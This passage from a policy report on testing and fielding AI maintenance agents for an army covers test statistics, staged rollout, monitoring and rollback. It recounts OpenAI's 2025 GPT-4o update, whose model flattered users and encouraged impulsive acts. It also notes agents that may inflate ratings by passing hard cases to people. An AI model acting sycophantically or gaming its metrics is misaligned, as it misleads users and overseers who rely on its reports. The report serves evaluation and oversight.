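If all 300 runs are clean, the buyer can claim an overall failure rate below 1%, but for any single condition, such as handwritten reports, the buyer can only claim a rate below about 5%. To cover all five conditions at once with 95% confidence, the buyer can only claim that each rate is below about 7.4%.

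The limits assume the runs are independent, so the buyer should collect reports from many mechanics, vehicles and bases, and use each report only once per vendor. All three vendors should get the same 300 reports.

The overall figure also holds only for this mix of conditions. Suppose an agent seriously fails on 4% of handwritten reports and never on anything else. Its failure rate is 0.8% in the test mix but 2% at a base where half the reports are handwritten. For that base, 300 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 2.4%, because all of the undetected failures could involve handwriting.

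### The calendar

| Month | Announced task | Other work | Decision the results may support |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Sorting reports by urgency | Publish the rules and stress conditions | Pay for February and repair the test equipment |
| February | Choosing a workshop | 12 rechecks | Drop a vendor after two bad months |
| March | Reserving parts | 12 rechecks and two days of free adversarial testing | Tell vendors which faults matter most |
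| April | Handling a full day's reports | 12 rechecks, and agents read live reports without acting | Let one unit try an agent, with a mechanic approving every action |
| May | Resuming work after an interruption | 12 rechecks and a rehearsal of returning to an older version | Decide who enters the final test |
| June | Vendor's choice, in the first week | 12 rechecks, a freeze on 8 June and the 300 final runs | Select a vendor and place a first order |

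Forty clean runs would still leave a possible failure rate of about 7%, so a single demonstration can't justify a large order, though it can expose a hopeless system. The buyer drops a vendor that makes ordinary errors on seven or more of the 30 ordinary reports in each of two consecutive months. An agent that is right 90% of the time has less than a one in 1,000 chance of doing this in any given pair of months, while an agent that is right 70% of the time has a 71% chance. Each vendor may name one rebuilding month in advance, and its score for that month doesn't count towards the two.

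### Stopping, extending and selecting

A vendor passes the final test if it has no more than one serious failure in the first 300 runs. If it has two or three, the testers run another 300 new reports on the same frozen release, 60 in each condition, and the vendor passes if it has no more than six serious failures in all 600 final runs. A vendor with four or more in the first 300 fails, so testers can stop at the fourth to save the mechanics' time.

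| True rate of serious failures | Passes at once | Passes after the extension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| 1% | 20% | 33% | 53% |
| 2% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.2% |

An agent exactly at the 2% limit therefore has about a 4% chance of passing, even with the extension. If all three vendors were at the limit and their errors were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be about 12%. To be fairly sure of passing, a vendor needs a true error rate of about 0.5%, and the buyer should explain this in January.

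Among the vendors that pass, the buyer chooses the one with the fewest ordinary errors in the first 300 final runs, or the cheapest if the difference is within the margin of error. The first order covers one brigade, and the army decides on the rest after three months of use. If several of the winner's serious failures involve the same condition, people continue to handle reports with that condition until the vendor has fixed the problem and passed a new test.

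If no agent passes, the buyer should extend the programme by two months rather than choose the least bad one. Vendors make repairs during that time, and the buyer then tests new frozen releases on 300 new reports. It allows only one retry. Testers stop testing any vendor that has obtained the secret reports.

### When the underlying model changes

Suppose the winning agent runs on a commercial language model, and its developer releases a new model on 10 July. The army has until 9 August to meet the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models. If the new model had come out during the June test, the vendor would have finished the test with the frozen model.

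The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new operational tests after fielding, but it excludes generative AI until test methods mature. The Department of War's newer *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) requires officials to check every AI capability against measurable benchmarks before deployment and to keep monitoring it in use, but it doesn't specify how many runs are enough.

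| Evidence from June | After the model changes |
|---|---|
| Tests of logins, permissions and database links | Still valid if that code is unchanged |
| Definitions of failure, thresholds and users' training | Still valid, after a short trial with users |
| Reports that exposed earlier faults | Reuse the reports but discard the old results |
| Demonstration scores | Rerun |
| Failure limit from the 300 runs | Rerun with 300 new reports |

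An older model's results can't be assumed to hold for a newer one, even if the newer model's average score is higher. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) 900 questions, 50 times each. They compared every pair of models on three benchmarks, and the average score rose in six of the nine comparisons. In those six, the newer model was still reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions, with its chance of a right answer at least 20 percentage points lower.

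Asking each model each question only once would have caught just 87 of the 202 reliable losses across the nine comparisons. It would also have shown 88 changes from right to wrong that were not reliable losses. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models were neither almost always right nor almost always wrong, so the losses may be rarer in routine work.

Some of the losses concerned format. On an instruction-following test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but only 0.04 points below under marking that tolerated small differences in format. Those differences can matter in use, since a parts database may reject a part number with a stray bracket that a person could still read.

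The buyer therefore reruns the 30 reports that matter most, including those that exposed earlier faults, ten times on the old model and ten times on the new one. These reports have known answers, so software can check the results. If the old model handles a report correctly all ten times and the new one only five, the difference is unlikely to be luck, and an engineer should investigate. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set like this whenever the model, the prompts or the way the system searches its documents changes, and after major updates to the documents.

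If another AI model helps to grade the runs, the buyer must freeze that model too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that when a newer version of Mistral-Small replaced the old one as a grader of proposals, it gave 93% of them the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. A buyer who updated the agent and its grader together couldn't tell which had caused a change in the scores.

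### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A release can be bad even when its test results are good and users are happy with it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

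According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

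Before launch, the GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the few users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. But some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, but no test before deployment measured it. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive results, and they launched the update.

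The rollout reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted.

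OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before deployment and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, offer some users early access so they could report problems, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

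This is the company's own account, and the company couldn't say exactly how much each change contributed. But the account shows why a small trial can fail to catch a problem. The live comparison measured whether users liked the model, and people often like a model that agrees with them. The army could make the same mistake by asking workshops to rate the new triage agent, because a busy workshop may prefer an agent that marks fewer jobs as urgent.

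The plan therefore lets any two testers hold a release for a week if they write down what seems wrong and propose a way to test it. This will sometimes delay a good release for no reason, but a week's delay does little harm while the old model still works. The episode also shows the benefit of acting quickly after a mistake, since OpenAI noticed the problem and reversed the update within days.

### Fielding the new model in stages

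The army can have the new model in limited use within 30 days if the tests go well.

| Days after release | Stage | Condition for continuing (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 30 important reports, ten runs each on the old and new models | No reliable loss on a dangerous fault |
| 4–10 | 300 new reports under stress | The same rule as in June |
| 11–16 | The agent reads live reports but doesn't act | No new kind of serious failure |
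| 17–24 | The agent proposes actions on 10% of reports, and a mechanic approves each one | No more than three serious failures in 160 reports |
| 25–30 | Wider use, or a return to the old model | The maintenance commander's decision |

Engineers call the third stage shadow mode. If the brigade files 200 reports a day, six days produce 1,200 comparisons between the old and new models. Mechanics need to judge only the reports on which the models disagree. If the models disagree on 8%, or 96 reports, the work takes about 16 hours. The mechanics will miss cases where both models make the same mistake, which is one reason to run the stress test first.

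*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests shadow mode or human approval for agents that can change records, while a tool that only summarises text could go straight to a share of live work. If the vendor changes the agent during the limited release, the new version counts as a new candidate and normally starts again.

Commercial practice can be much faster. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed system and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. That suits a website with millions of visitors, but in this brigade it would cover only 10 to 40 reports. An agent that seriously fails on 2% of reports would have an 82% chance of showing no serious failure in 10 reports and a 45% chance in 40. The length of each stage should therefore be set in reports, not hours.

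Staging need not slow development much. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) explain that new versions of the bank Nubank's customer-service agents must pass tests on real or simulated conversations before live trials. They found that scores on those tests correlated strongly with later results from customers, and that better tests let the team work faster. The researchers work for the bank. Customer service is also easier to measure than vehicle safety, since customers can say straight away whether they are satisfied.

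If the stress test needs an extension, the army will miss the 30-day target and should keep using the old model in the meantime. It can also skip a release. When new models arrive every month or two, testing each one takes 300 new runs and 50 hours of judging. That is worth doing only if the new model offers a useful improvement, or if the old one has a security flaw or is about to become unavailable.

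### What to monitor and when to roll back

| Signal | Trigger (illustrative) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent changes a record it had no reason to touch | Once | Stop the agent immediately |
| Other serious failures in the approval stage | Four in 160 reports | Return to the old model |
| Mechanics reject the agent's proposals | Twice the old model's rate over 160 reports | Return to shadow mode |
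| The agent's use of the parts database changes | Up or down by half | Rerun the stress tests |
| The agent passes more reports to people | Up by half | Check whether it is avoiding hard cases |

An agent with a true serious-failure rate of 0.5% has only about a 1% chance of four or more serious failures in 160 reports, compared with 89% for an agent with a rate of 4%. The last trigger matters because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, a support agent's ratings can rise simply because it hands difficult cases to people.

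For every report, the buyer should log the model and prompt versions and each database request, permission check and human intervention, much as *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends. The buyer should also test the triggers before relying on them. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied how to compare model versions while the incoming data are changing. A cold week in January, for example, may produce more battery faults and more rejected proposals whichever model is running. The testers can replay three months of old reports to see how often each trigger would have gone off for no good reason.

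Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested several signals for identifying which answers an update had broken in small open models, and found that none was best everywhere. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparing the old and new models' probabilities helped more often with harder mathematics and code. They also tried sending the riskiest cases back to the old model, which could work for dangerous faults if the army keeps both models running.

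One named person, such as the duty maintenance officer, must have the authority to stop the agent without asking the vendor or the programme office. That person also needs a list of everything the agent has done since the change. Returning to the old model doesn't cancel an order for the wrong gearbox or recall a truck with bad brakes, so staff must review the list and correct any mistakes by hand.

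The plan includes a rehearsal in May because the return needs practice. The Department of Defense's *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) has developmental testers carry out the procedure and operational testers confirm that it works in realistic conditions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise puts tests of rollback and monitoring before full deployment.

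The old model also has to be available. The Department of War's January strategy tells programme managers to use modular designs that allow "component replacement at commercial velocity", which should also make it easy to restore an earlier model. But AI companies retire old models on their own schedules, so the contract should guarantee access to the previous model for at least 90 days after each change.

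Going back to the older model can also introduce errors. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared two versions of Meta's Llama as judges of whether documents were relevant to a search. With one prompt, moving from version 3 to 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct assessments, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. After a few months, mechanics may depend on things that only the new model does well, so the rehearsal should include their current work.

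### Signs that the plan is failing

The clearest warning is a demonstration score that rises while stress results stay flat. Suppose a vendor's agent gets 63 of 90 ordinary reports right from January to March and 84 of 90 from April to June. Under stress, it gets 15 of 30 right in the first period and 16 of 30 in the second. The vendor is probably working on what the audience sees. With only 30 stress runs per period, the buyer could miss a real gain of 20 points, so it should also check the combined results for all three vendors. If they show the same pattern, the buyer can use stress conditions for 20 of the 40 monthly runs and give those runs more weight in the score.

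Other signs are easier to miss:

- Old tasks fail more often in the rechecks each month, because vendors are adding features faster than they can test them.
- Vendors fix only the stress conditions that came up in recent demonstrations.
- Testers record objections, but no objection has ever delayed a release.
- Officials raise the 2% limit in June, after they have seen the results.
- Most failures in service are of kinds that the test never included.

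The last of these means the list of stress conditions is out of date. The testers should add reports based on the new failures before the next model arrives.

### A cheaper version for field trials

A test of drones or vehicles can't use 600 runs per vendor. At $20,000 a flight, the 1,800 flights for three vendors would cost $36 million. A smaller plan with 60 flights per vendor would cost $3.6 million. Each vendor would fly 24 times for demonstrations, six times for rechecks and 30 times with the frozen release, with those 30 flights split into six for each stress condition. If none of the 30 final flights fails, the buyer can rule out failure rates above 9.5% overall, but only those above 39% for any one condition. That result could support a small supervised purchase.

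Simulation can fill some of the gap. The same Department of Defense manual that excludes generative AI allows testers to use validated simulation alongside live trials of other AI systems. Before each live flight, the testers should write down the simulator's prediction. If it predicts 30 successes and three flights fail, they should stop using it to support claims about reliability. Even after 30 correct predictions, the simulator could still be wrong on 9.5% of such flights.

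The buyer can also save money by giving the second vendor the full final test only if the leading vendor fails it. After that, it can buy ten drones and have a unit fly each once a day without changing the software. In 27 days the unit would add 270 flights to the original 30, and if all 300 were clean, the overall limit would fall to 1%. The unit would probably have flown many of these missions for training anyway. But the flights must include the five stress conditions in equal numbers, or the 1% will apply mainly to the weather and terrain the unit trained in.
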